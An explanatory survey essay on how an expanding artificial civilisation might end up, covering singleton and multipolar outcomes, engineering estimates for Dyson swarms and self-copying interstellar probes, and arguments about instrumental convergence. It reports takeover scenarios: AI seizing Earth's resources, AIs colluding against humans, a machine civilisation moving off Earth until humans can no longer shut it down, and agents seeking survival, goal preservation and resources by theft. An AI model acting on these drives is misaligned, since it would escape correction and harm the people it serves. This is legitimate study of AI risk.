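# Long-run outcomes of an expanding artificial civilisation: expansion, cooperation and indifference

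## The possible outcomes and the questions that separate them

AI systems may one day run most industry on Earth and then expand it into space. Writers in AI safety, economics, astronomy and moral philosophy have proposed long-run outcomes that fall into three broad groups. One power may take everything it can reach, several parties may divide or share what there is, or the machines may pursue their own goals without regard to anyone else.

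An artificial civilisation is a population of AI systems that runs its own industry and can maintain and extend it without human labour. None exists. The closest published definition is in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026). A civilisation reaches what Ivliev calls "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry" once it can sustain a self-extending industrial and computing system beyond its home planet with limited biological intervention. This requires much more than rockets or a space station, but much less than control of a whole star's energy. Ivliev lists some early components, including the orbital data-centre satellite that SpaceX unveiled in June 2026, but people still design, build and launch such hardware.

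Economists can define a similar threshold by income. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) places "breakaway" at the point where physical capital and artificial labour earn enough to maintain the automated system and pay for its advance without savings from human wages. An economy could pass that point while still depending on human electricians, so breakaway alone does not make it an artificial civilisation.

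An end state is a long-run arrangement of power, resources and values that tends to persist once reached, though not necessarily for ever. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that all stars will stop shining in about 10<sup>14</sup> years and that proton decay will end matter in its current form in about 10<sup>36</sup> years.

End states differ first in how many powers they contain. A singleton is a world order with one highest-level decision-maker that can prevent any threat to its control. The philosopher Bostrom, who introduced the term, adds in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) that the decision-maker must control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A dictatorship could qualify, but so could a democratic world republic, or a moral code that nearly everyone follows and that its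 followers can enforce on the rest. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. In a multipolar outcome, several independent powers persist and none can overrule the others.

### One picture of each family

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes how a single power could expand by building a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. A company or state starts by mining asteroids, turns the rock into collectors, and uses their power to mine more rock. For decades little seems to happen, and then growth becomes very fast. In the construction plan the essay draws on, the builders mine 99% of the material in the last four of thirty-one years. A rival that started slightly later could have a fifth of the leader's energy, and the leader could use the difference to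 destroy the rival's equipment. The essay describes the construction times as a "subjective opinion".

*Gains from Trade through Compromise*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a simpler illustration of sharing. Deep ecologists want wild nature left alone, and animal welfarists want less animal suffering. If the two groups fight for total control at even odds, each gets half of what it wants on average. But their aims are not exact opposites, so some mixed policy should give each side more than half. Two machine powers could be in the same position. If one wanted starlight for computation and the other wanted living planets preserved, the first could build around stars without living planets, and both might get most of what they cared about.

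Indifference means giving no weight to the interests of others. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes a superintelligence (an AI system or group of systems that far exceeds humans at almost all cognitive tasks) that captures Earth's resources and covers the planet's surface with datacenters and energy infrastructure. People die because the land and energy they live on are used for something else. Indifference can also be harmless. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) imagines an AI that ignores people as people ignore the bacteria in their gut, and that might reshape the planet in ways that let humans survive or in ways that end biological life.

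### Six questions

Which of these pictures comes closest to the truth depends mainly on six questions:

1. Can the machines expand?
2. Do they want to?
3. How many powers are there?
4. Can those powers make binding agreements?
5. Do they value weaker parties?
6. Do their values last?

Whether a civilisation can expand depends on physics and engineering. Most proposals rely on the self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds. Expansion is limited to the reachable universe, which is the set of galaxies that a probe launched now could ever reach, given the speed of light and the expansion of space. Ivliev roughly estimates that probes travelling at 1% of light speed would cross the disk of our galaxy in about ten million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

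A civilisation that is able to expand may not want to. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. How strongly an agent would seek more resources depends on its preferences. An agent with linear preferences values each extra unit of resources as much as the last, so another galaxy is always worth having, while an agent with satiable preferences is nearly satisfied by a small amount. Ivliev reports a disagreement with Sergey Popov, who argues that galactic expansion may owe its appeal to prestige and romance, which a rational AI could discard. Ivliev answers that outposts around other stars are also insurance.

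The number of powers may depend on whether one party gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take complete control if it chooses. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the effect on world politics as a move "from anarchy to hierarchy". Distance works against central control. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) argues that interstellar expansion escapes the home planet's control almost immediately. If so, a singleton could split into many powers as it spreads.

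Several powers with the same weapons and aims might end up either at peace or in an arms race. Game theorists usually find more than one equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which no party gains by changing course alone. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) stresses that equilibria can differ sharply in welfare. Binding agreements would help the parties reach a good equilibrium and stay there, but such agreements are hard to make. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, observes that humans may be unable to commit credibly to continued cooperation with an AI, and that the AI may be unable to show that it will not seize a later chance to take over.

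A treaty protects the parties that can enforce it. For everyone else, possibly including all humans, much depends on whether the stronger parties care about them. Whether an AI cares about people is a separate question from whether it is aligned. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from what its developers or users intended, might still care about people in some unintended way, and an AI that obeys its owner perfectly might serve an owner who cares about nobody.

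Even a kind civilisation could change over millions of years through value drift, a gradual and unintended change in its goals or those of its copies. The opposite is lock-in, where values or institutions become stable for a very long time. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. Such stability would preserve a cruel arrangement as well as a good one.

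The answers are partly independent, so one scenario can combine several families. In Potapov's scenario, a machine civilisation cooperates with people at first because it needs Earth's factories for precision parts. It builds up industry elsewhere, perhaps on Mars, and humans gradually lose the ability to shut it down. By then it has little reason to fight over Earth. "This pathway does not assume benevolence", Potapov writes. The civilisation cooperates, then expands, and may end up indifferent. Peace is less secure if the civilisation has linear preferences, because it would still have a use for Earth's matter.

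Machine powers could cooperate with each other and still be indifferent to humans. Two powers able to destroy each other might divide the Galaxy by treaty, keep every clause, and dismantle Earth because neither values its inhabitants. Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) raises a near-term version, in which AI systems collude with one another against humans. Bostrom also allows that a singleton, a single power at the top, could contain a great many independent agents pursuing separate goals, as a liberal democracy does.

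### Earlier classifications

Bostrom sorts futures by whether a singleton forms. He judged it "more likely true than not" that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form one, citing the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to city-states, nation states and global institutions. That trend is weak evidence about what would happen in space, since all of it took place on one planet. Bostrom also says that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

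Baum and colleagues sort possible outcomes into four classes by the size of civilisation over time. In a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is. In a catastrophe trajectory, it suffers major harm. In a technological transformation trajectory, technology puts it on a fundamentally different course, and in an astronomical trajectory, it expands into the cosmos. The classes overlap, because a technological breakthrough could cause either a catastrophe or expansion. Baum and colleagues think the status quo is unlikely to persist. They count as "human" any civilisation that traces back to the current human population, including one led by machines that people engineered. Their definition would therefore include an artificial civilisation that had killed every human.

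The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* focuses on the position of humans. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises its twelve scenarios. In three of them superintelligence never arrives, because a surveillance state bans it, society returns to pre-technological life, or humanity destroys itself first. In "conquerors", AI gets rid of people because it sees them as a threat or a waste of resources, and in "zookeeper" it keeps some of them in unhappy captivity. In "descendants", people accept the AIs that replace them as worthy heirs. In "libertarian utopia", humans and superintelligences live side by side under property rights. Conn's summaries leave out whether any of these societies spreads to other stars. The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, describe a comparable scenario called Singularia, in which self-improving AIs amount to an alien civilisation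 that happens to treat people as benevolent gods would.

Amadori and colleagues classify expert beliefs about AI into dominance, extinction and replacement doctrines. Experts who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage and keep the AI under control. Those who hold the extinction doctrine largely agree about the pace and power of AI but expect humanity to lose control of it. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over some or most human tasks, while separate states and a recognisable economy survive. Many experts hedge between these positions. The classification has no separate category for several AI powers that bargain among themselves, and its extinction doctrine includes futures where people survive under permanent subjugation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse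 and permanent disempowerment, which matters here because an indifferent civilisation could produce any of them.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that even with aligned AI, a small group of humans might seize power, and societies would still have to settle who owns resources in space and what rights digital beings have. They therefore reject the "all or nothing" view, held by some writers, that the outcome depends only on whether AI is aligned.

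### The evidence and its limits

Physics offers the firmest evidence, but only about what is possible. It does not determine which possible project an agent will choose. Physics has sometimes helped people make good forecasts. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* credits Arthur C. Clarke with being about 19 years ahead in proposing satellites for worldwide communication. Epoch AI says it chose its examples to illustrate the point, so they don't show how often such forecasts succeed.

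Economic models also estimate how fast change happens, and these estimates can be very sensitive to a single assumption. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate growth in "AI research effort", the research-relevant thinking that all AI systems together contribute. Over a decade, it grows at least 10<sup>11</sup>-fold in their moderate scenario. If AI-written improvements to AI software lead to further improvements, the minimum is a million times higher, at 10<sup>17</sup>-fold. They give such a feedback loop roughly even odds of producing accelerating progress.

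Game theory shows what would follow once the players and payoffs are specified. Saklakov gives formal results for one AI facing one unified human authority and leaves the case of many AIs to future work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds four strategic worlds, depending on the size of the winner's advantage and the level of technological uncertainty. In one, both players find it rational to pause, and in another a race is the only stable outcome. Nobody has yet been able to measure the winner's advantage from superintelligence.

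Astronomers have found no other civilisation and no sign of a grabby one, meaning one that expands fast, lasts long, visibly changes the space it occupies and prevents new civilisations from arising there. Ivliev concludes that probably no old, stable civilisation with autonomous space industry ever arose within reach of us. If Popov's argument is right, such civilisations might instead exist and stay at home. Baum and colleagues mention the possibility that rapid growth cannot continue at galactic scale. Ivliev treats the absence of alien artefacts as evidence, but the probe in Ivliev's estimates weighs ten kilograms, and a dormant one on an asteroid would be easy to miss.

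Tests of AI agents are the closest thing to experimental evidence on these questions. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reviews a study by Piatti and colleagues that tested whether simulated societies of agents could share a common resource. Across 15 models and three scenarios, the societies collapsed in 43 of the 45 combinations. In another simulation, Emergence World, a society went from stable government to total collapse when the experimenters changed only the model. In *The Energy Society* (2026), every piece of text an agent generates uses up part of a limited budget, and the agent stops operating when the budget runs out. The smaller agents were unexpectedly resilient. Because behaviour in these tests depends so much on the particular model, the results are a poor guide to systems that nobody has built. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) finds that the field still lacks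 a coherent framework for defining and modelling such societies.

None of this yields reliable probabilities. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, but as far as anyone knows, nothing like an artificial civilisation has ever arisen. Baum and colleagues face a milder form of this problem with the industrial revolution. It began only once, in Britain, so nobody can say whether the few thousand years between farming and industry were typical. The six questions also interact, so multiplying separate estimates would give the wrong answer even if each estimate were sound.

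Experts disagree too widely for their opinions to fill the gap. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as a permanent loss of human control. Amadori and colleagues collect individual estimates of extinction risk, which range from 0% for Yann LeCun to over 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Geoffrey Hinton at 50%. LeCun and Hinton have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

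## How fast self-copying machines could spread from Earth

An industry that can build copies of itself grows by doubling, so the speed of its expansion depends mainly on how long each doubling takes. Suppose a seed factory of 10<sup>9</sup> kilograms (a million tonnes) lands on Mercury and converts the planet into copies of itself. Mercury has a mass of about 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> kilograms, so converting all of it would take 48 doublings. That is 4 years at one month per doubling, or 48 years at one year per doubling. The size of the seed matters much less, since a seed a thousand times heavier would save only ten doublings. The factories would process 99% of the material in the last seven doublings.

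In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) follow this kind of growth from a small solar array on Mercury to probes leaving for billions of other galaxies. They wanted to sharpen the puzzle of why astronomers see no aliens, but most of the paper is a construction plan. They use exploratory engineering, which means working out which machines known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build.

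The plan needs two assumptions. The first is that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does. Bacteria copy themselves and brains think, so this would make self-copying machines and AI achievable. The second is that machines can take over any task that anyone can perform, including building more machines, which would mean that size alone no longer rules out a job. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the technologies to be available "over the next few millennia", a much vaguer estimate than the few decades they allow for construction.

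Epoch AI complained in July 2026 that hardly anyone tries to estimate how long it would take to invent the necessary technology. It cited Ajeya Cotra's forecast that a population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that automated AI research would quickly produce AIs far better than human experts, but whether those AIs could build a starship in two years also depends on how hard starships are to build. Epoch AI wants researchers to estimate the time needed to develop one specific machine, given a stated number of AI workers, their speed and the robots they control. It could think of only one public example of such an estimate, a study of energy production by Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving.

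### Automated industry on Earth

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* divides the automation of physical work into three stages. In the first, AI directs human manual workers. The forum version estimates that this stage brings about a tenfold gain, because workers become twice as productive, organisations run three times better and twice as many people do manual work. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, machines assemble products atom by atom.

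Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an economy run by robots could double its output roughly every year, a result Binder also discusses in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*. The calculation starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Binder replaces human labour in the tables with robots and computing, includes only production methods that factories use now or have used before, and works out how fast the whole system could reproduce itself. The shortest possible doubling time is about seven months with today's energy sources, and about 17 months if today's solar panels replaced fossil fuels, because the panels are slow to make up for the resources used to build them.

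Binder redesigns the solar power system in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, the study that Epoch AI singled out. Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as their manufacture used, and most of their mass helps them survive decades outdoors. Binder's panels would last one year and use as little material as possible. A complete system with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. If that were the only limit, the system could double every week. Including the energy needed to build the factories raises the doubling time to 13 days, and including the time needed to build them and process materials raises it to 16. Across four designs, with up to twelve days of delay at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

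The 16-day doubling time is an estimate for energy alone, and it assumes abundant robot labour and a type of solar cell, the perovskite tandem, that nobody yet deploys at scale. Binder thinks that robots, vehicles and computer chips could limit growth more, since their supply chains are longer and they are more complex to make. Earth would also fill up quickly. By Binder's figures, going from the current 18 terawatts to 6,000 terawatts, with panels on all land, would take only about eight doublings, or a little over four months. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out much sooner, near 100 terawatts, although seawater contains more iodine and another design might avoid caesium. An economy growing at this speed would soon have to look for room and materials off Earth.

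Spreading from Earth would also require AI that can run an industry without people there to help. The evaluation organisation METR measures one part of that ability. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's November results, in which public models had horizons of up to 27 hours and horizons doubled about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the longest horizon would reach a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in just under two years. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error of plausible size could shift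 the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The tasks in METR's time-horizon tests are mostly software work with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An unattended mine would raise many problems without checkable answers, including some involving broken machinery. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that large language models suit the human social world but not the physical one, because they do not learn by sensing and moving. Ellery would instead combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and still regards self-replicating machines as a near-term prospect.

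### Industry in orbit

Ellery considers the Moon an ideal manufacturing base and suggests machines could build even nuclear reactors from lunar material. So far, companies have sent computers made on Earth into orbit, which is much simpler.

Google launched a prototype satellite for Project Suncatcher on 1 October 2026 (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). It carries four of Google's AI chips and tests how they withstand radiation, physical stress and extreme temperatures, according to Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026). By the end of the month it had sent back its first AI response, which Beals calls the first from a data-centre-class chip of this kind in orbit (2026, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). Google describes the project as long-term research.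 The project is attractive because a satellite in the right orbit can generate up to eight times as much solar power as it could on the ground.

SpaceX's plans are far larger, but its purpose-built AI satellite has yet to fly. In June, TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) reported that the design, called AI1, is 20 metres tall with a 70-metre wingspan. In November the US Federal Communications Commission authorised up to a million satellites for a constellation named Starmind. SpaceX must have one in orbit by 2033 and all of them by 2040, according to MadRobot's *SpaceX wins US approval to launch 1 million AI data centre satellites* (2026). Hu (2026) writes in *SpaceX获首张“太空数据中心许可证”，马斯克太空算力愿景更近了* that the first launch may come in late 2027, and that operators sometimes apply for more satellites than they intend to launch.

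Some of the supporting hardware is further along. Nvidia unveiled a computing platform for the satellites on 1 December (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). Two weeks earlier, SpaceX caught the upper stage of its Starship rocket after an orbital flight for the first time, according to *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time* (Jewett, 2026). But SpaceX did not recover the booster on that flight, and Starmind's economics depend heavily on cheap, reusable launches.

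Ivliev reports that SpaceX's longer-range targets are to add computing satellites at a rate of one gigawatt a year by the end of 2027 and one terawatt a year within several years after that. Each AI1 satellite averages 120 kilowatts, so a terawatt a year would mean launching about eight million of them annually, while the licence allows one million in total. That million would use about 120 gigawatts, or three parts in 10<sup>16</sup> of the Sun's output. Ivliev calls the targets commercial ambitions rather than validated engineering.

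The constellation would grow only as fast as factories and rockets on Earth could supply it. SpaceX's distant vision includes factories on the Moon that make solar cells and radiators, and an electromagnetic launcher to throw satellites into deep space. But this lunar industry still couldn't fully copy itself unless it also made its own chips and robots.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg start their Dyson swarm with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mines and electromagnetic launchers, which send material to factories in orbit, and the finished collectors beam power back to the mines. The plan assumes that:

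- the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as usable power,
- a tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet,
- half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors, and
- it takes five years to turn mined rock into a working collector in the right orbit.

Under these assumptions, the builders would consume the whole planet in 31 years and 85 days. The single-power scenario in *3 stages of competition for the long term future* uses this schedule.

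Sunlight near Mercury is so intense that in five years one square metre of collector would supply enough energy to lift the material for several hundred more. The finished swarm would cover 4.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> square metres, which is 55 doublings from the first square kilometre, so the schedule implies a doubling about every seven months. That happens to match Binder's fastest rate for an automated economy that uses existing production methods. However, Binder's economy has Earth's mines, roads and atmosphere, and nobody has yet operated a mine on another planet.

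A more specific objection comes from thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. To pull Mercury apart against its own gravity, the builders must supply about 1.8 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules, the planet's gravitational binding energy. The Sun emits that much in 80 minutes, so energy is not scarce. The trouble is the waste heat from the machines on the surface. Mercury can lose heat to space only by radiating it, at a rate

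P = σAT<sup>4</sup>,

where A is the planet's surface area (7.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> square metres), T is the surface temperature in kelvin and σ is a physical constant. If the swarm sent the Sun's whole output to Mercury as heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. Most of Mercury's minerals melt at around 2,000 K.

The table shows how long the job would take if the surface stayed at a fixed temperature. It assumes, as thequantummilkman does, that every joule of lifting produces one joule of heat, and it ignores the fact that the planet would shrink.

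| Surface temperature | Effect on materials | Heat radiated | Time to supply the binding energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Most rock stays solid | 4.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> W | 13,600 years |
| 2,000 K | Rock and iron melt | 6.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> W | 850 years |
| 3,000 K | Rock and iron boil | 3.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> W | 170 years |
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant solids melt | 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> W | 53 years |

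Even these times are optimistic, because only a tenth of the power in the original plan lifts material. If all the rest became heat at the surface, each time in the table would be nine times longer. Growth could follow the planned curve for about two decades before the heat stopped it. The 31-year figure therefore looks wrong for the planet as a whole, unless the builders find a way to keep most of the heat off the surface.

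thequantummilkman considers several ways round the problem, including launchers that float on lava in tungsten barges. Pumping the heat into the planet's interior would not help for long, because at full solar power all of Mercury would melt within hours. Another idea is to toss rock a few hundred metres up and catch it with heavy satellites that swoop past, so that much of the heat ends up in the satellites.

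The simplest way around the heat limit may be to use less of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the planet could supply enough iron for sheets half a millimetre thick, but they think a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts is more likely. If the whole swarm needed only 1% of Mercury, lifting that material would take about 1.7% of the energy needed to lift the whole planet. The heat limit would then allow the work to finish in about 14 years at 2,000 K or 230 years at 1,000 K. The asteroid belt, which has about 0.7% of Mercury's mass, could supply much of the same material, and its scattered pieces would shed heat more easily. A full swarm therefore still looks physically possible, but it would more likely take centuries than decades if the machinery has to stand on solid ground.

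### Probes to other stars

A civilisation could reach other stars without a Dyson swarm if it were willing to wait. At 1% of light speed, the ten-kilogram probe that Ivliev proposes would have about 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules of kinetic energy. A square kilometre of solar collectors near Earth would receive that much energy in less than a day. One launch a year for 10,000 years would send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light years. If each successful probe made two or three more from local material, the civilisation would have between a million and a billion sites within a few million years.

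The probe must also stop when it arrives. At 1% of light speed this is cheap, and a good fission rocket would add less than a third to the probe's mass. At half of light speed, the rocket would have to weigh about a million times as much as its payload. Armstrong and Sandberg use the relativistic rocket equation,

Δv = c tanh[(u/c) ln(m<sub>0</sub>/m<sub>1</sub>)],

where Δv is the speed the rocket can lose, c is the speed of light, u is the effective exhaust speed, m<sub>0</sub> is the mass before braking and m<sub>1</sub> is the mass that remains. Their fission exhaust leaves at about 4% of light speed. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, which multiplied by 0.04 gives 0.55, and tanh(0.55) is 0.5. A payload of 30 grams therefore needs a probe of roughly 30 tonnes.

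With ratios like this, the payload has to be light. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on 30 grams for the replicator, the part of the probe that lands and makes copies. They compare it to an acorn, which can weigh as little as one gram and grows into a tree that produces more acorns. A replicator would have to do this on an asteroid, so they allow extra mass for manipulator arms and an AI. Stored at the density of DNA, all the necessary instructions would weigh a few grams at most. As an upper limit they take a 1980 design by Robert Freitas, which would weigh 500 tonnes and need 500 years to copy itself. Nobody knows how to build either machine, but the 500-tonne one would require far less miniaturisation.

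### Probes to other galaxies

For journeys between galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg would launch the probes with beams or fixed electromagnetic guns, powered by the swarm, so that each probe carries only the fuel it needs to stop. They consider three kinds of rocket for braking, as well as a probe with no braking rocket, which would rely on the expansion of space to slow it relative to a distant galaxy.

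| Braking method | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
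| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The "six hours" in the paper's title is how long the swarm would have to devote all its power to the launch in the fusion case, if it turned a third of the Sun's output into usable power and the guns were 50% efficient. The journeys would take millions or billions of years. Faster probes can also reach more galaxies before the expansion of space carries them out of range. Measured in today's distances, the limit is about 4 billion light years at half of light speed and about 13 billion at 99%.

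Each probe would fly directly to its target galaxy, build a swarm there and send a second wave of probes to nearly every star in that galaxy. Two or three generations of copying would be enough to reach almost every star in range.

Armstrong and Sandberg name two weak points, the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. They assume a fission rocket that extracts 90% of the theoretically available energy, but say current reactor designs could reach a little over 50%. At 50%, the same equation gives a probe of about 3,400 tonnes, a hundred times heavier than at 90%. The launch would then take about two days, a minor delay for a civilisation with a Dyson swarm.

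Dust could be a much bigger problem at the highest speed. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about 10<sup>-12</sup> kilograms hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

R = e<sup>dAρ</sup>,

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. Armstrong and Sandberg get R ≈ 31 for the longest journeys and round it up to 40. With ten times as much dust, the exponent would rise from 3.4 to 34, and each of the most distant galaxies would need about 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> probes. The slower probes are much less sensitive, because only larger and rarer grains can destroy them. For these R is below 2, and ten times the dust would raise it to about a thousand at most.

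The plan also requires machines that still work after millions of years in space, which no engineer has been able to test. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that there might be a basic limit on how long machines can function, though they see no theoretical reason for one.

Dust is much denser inside the Milky Way than between galaxies, so a direct launch from the Solar System may be impossible at these speeds. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest staging posts a few thousand parsecs outside the Galaxy, at least 10,000 light years away. A probe travelling at half of light speed would need 20,000 years or more to reach one, and it would then have to find enough material and energy to launch the other probes.

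## Why an artificial civilisation might want to expand

There are two main reasons to expect that a civilisation able to build interstellar probes would launch them, though it might choose not to. One is instrumental convergence, since almost any agent with long-term goals could use more resources. The other is selection. If a few factions expand while the rest stay at home, the few could end up with most of the resources even if the majority dislikes expansion.

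### Resources as a means to almost any goal

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that an AI with a harmless goal may still cause harm unless its designers take great care. Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that an AI will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that would play better with more computing power and with money for chess books and tutors. Its goal therefore gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to hurry, because getting resources early lets it use them for longer and keep others from taking them.

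*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) combines this idea with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence might want nothing except to calculate digits of pi. An observer could not infer that goal from its intelligence, but might still predict some of the means it would choose. Bostrom lists these means as survival, keeping its goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

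A desire for resources leads to expansion through space only under certain conditions:

- The agent has goals about the outside world and makes plans to achieve them.
- Its goals reach far enough into the future for distant resources to help.
- More matter and energy would serve those goals better.
- The resources are worth more to the agent than they cost.
- No rival and no competing goal stands in the way.

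Bostrom expects mature technology to make resources both useful and easy to acquire. Advanced machines could turn raw matter and energy into computers, defences or living things, so these resources could serve almost any goal. Most of the effort would go into building and launching one successful self-copying probe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to defend the planet, and extra computers to work out how best to run it. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring equipment to check that it had made 32, as long as it had no better use for its effort.

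This argument can apply even to an impatient civilisation. Suppose a civilisation discounts the future by 1% a year, so that a benefit next year counts about 1% less than the same benefit now. It would care very little today about the resources that a probe could win 100 million years from now. But Bostrom points out that it would care equally little about the resources needed to launch that probe, so the launch could still be worthwhile when the time came.

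Only the delay between launch and arrival reduces the value of sending a probe. At 1% of light speed, a probe takes 400 years to reach a star four light years away, and a discount rate of 1% a year divides the value of arriving by about 50. That reduction is small compared with the energy available, because the Sun emits in one second several trillion times the kinetic energy of a ten-kilogram probe at that speed. A flight to the Andromeda galaxy at half of light speed would take about five million years, and even a discount rate of 0.01% a year would divide the value of arriving by about 10<sup>217</sup>. An impatient civilisation might therefore spread from star to star through the Milky Way but never send a probe to another galaxy.

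### How much an agent would risk for more

Suppose an agent can keep one star for certain, or give it up for a 1% chance of 10<sup>10</sup> stars and a 99% chance of nothing. An agent that maximises expected value compares the value of one star with 1% of the value of 10<sup>10</sup> stars. The table shows the result for four kinds of preference, where n is the number of stars.

| Preference | Value of n stars | One star for certain | The gamble | Lowest chance of winning the agent would accept |
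|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | n | 1 | 100,000,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Mildly diminishing | √n | 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Strongly diminishing | ln(1 + n) | 0.69 | 0.23 | 3% |
| Satiable | n/(n + 0.01) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99% |

The linear agent takes the gamble, and would take it at far worse odds. It would have the same reason to fight a war that offered the same odds. The satiable agent already has 99% of everything it could want, so it refuses unless it is almost certain to win.

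The satiable agent might still expand, because launching a probe does not put its first star at risk. A second star would raise its satisfaction from 0.990 to 0.995. With a million stars, gaining another would add only about 10<sup>-14</sup>, but the energy needed to launch one more probe would be worth even less. Satiation lowers the value of both the energy spent and the star gained, because both are resources.

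When expansion takes few resources, an agent with satiable preferences would hold back only if expansion had some other drawback, such as the danger that distant copies become rivals. Such an agent and one that values resources linearly might both settle the same empty galaxy, but the linear agent would risk much more to get it.

### Does wanting something useful mean pursuing it?

The philosopher Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help with most people's goals, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and would probably fail. Bostrom's defenders might answer that a superintelligence could acquire resources with few drawbacks. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so this answer already assumes something about the superintelligence's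 desires.

To avoid such assumptions, Gallow imagines an agent with random desires and asks what it would probably do. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ D(W) P<sub>A</sub>(W),

where D(W) is how much the agent wants a possible world W, P<sub>A</sub>(W) is the probability of that world if the agent does A, and the sum runs over all possible worlds. Gallow draws each D(W) independently from distributions that have the same average and are symmetric around it. In any one-off choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. If the acts are "launch a probe" and "stay at home", random desires favour neither.

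Gallow does find that the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve its own desires, and allow more choices later. The last bias is easiest to see in a game where the agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes, the first has a one-in-ten chance of being the agent's favourite, so the agent waits nine times out of ten.

An agent that prefers to have further choices doesn't always prefer safety or resources. Gallow imagines a game in which the safe option ends play, while Russian roulette gives survivors another choice. An agent with random desires will often choose roulette. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources and concludes that the three biases at best weakly support Bostrom's fears.

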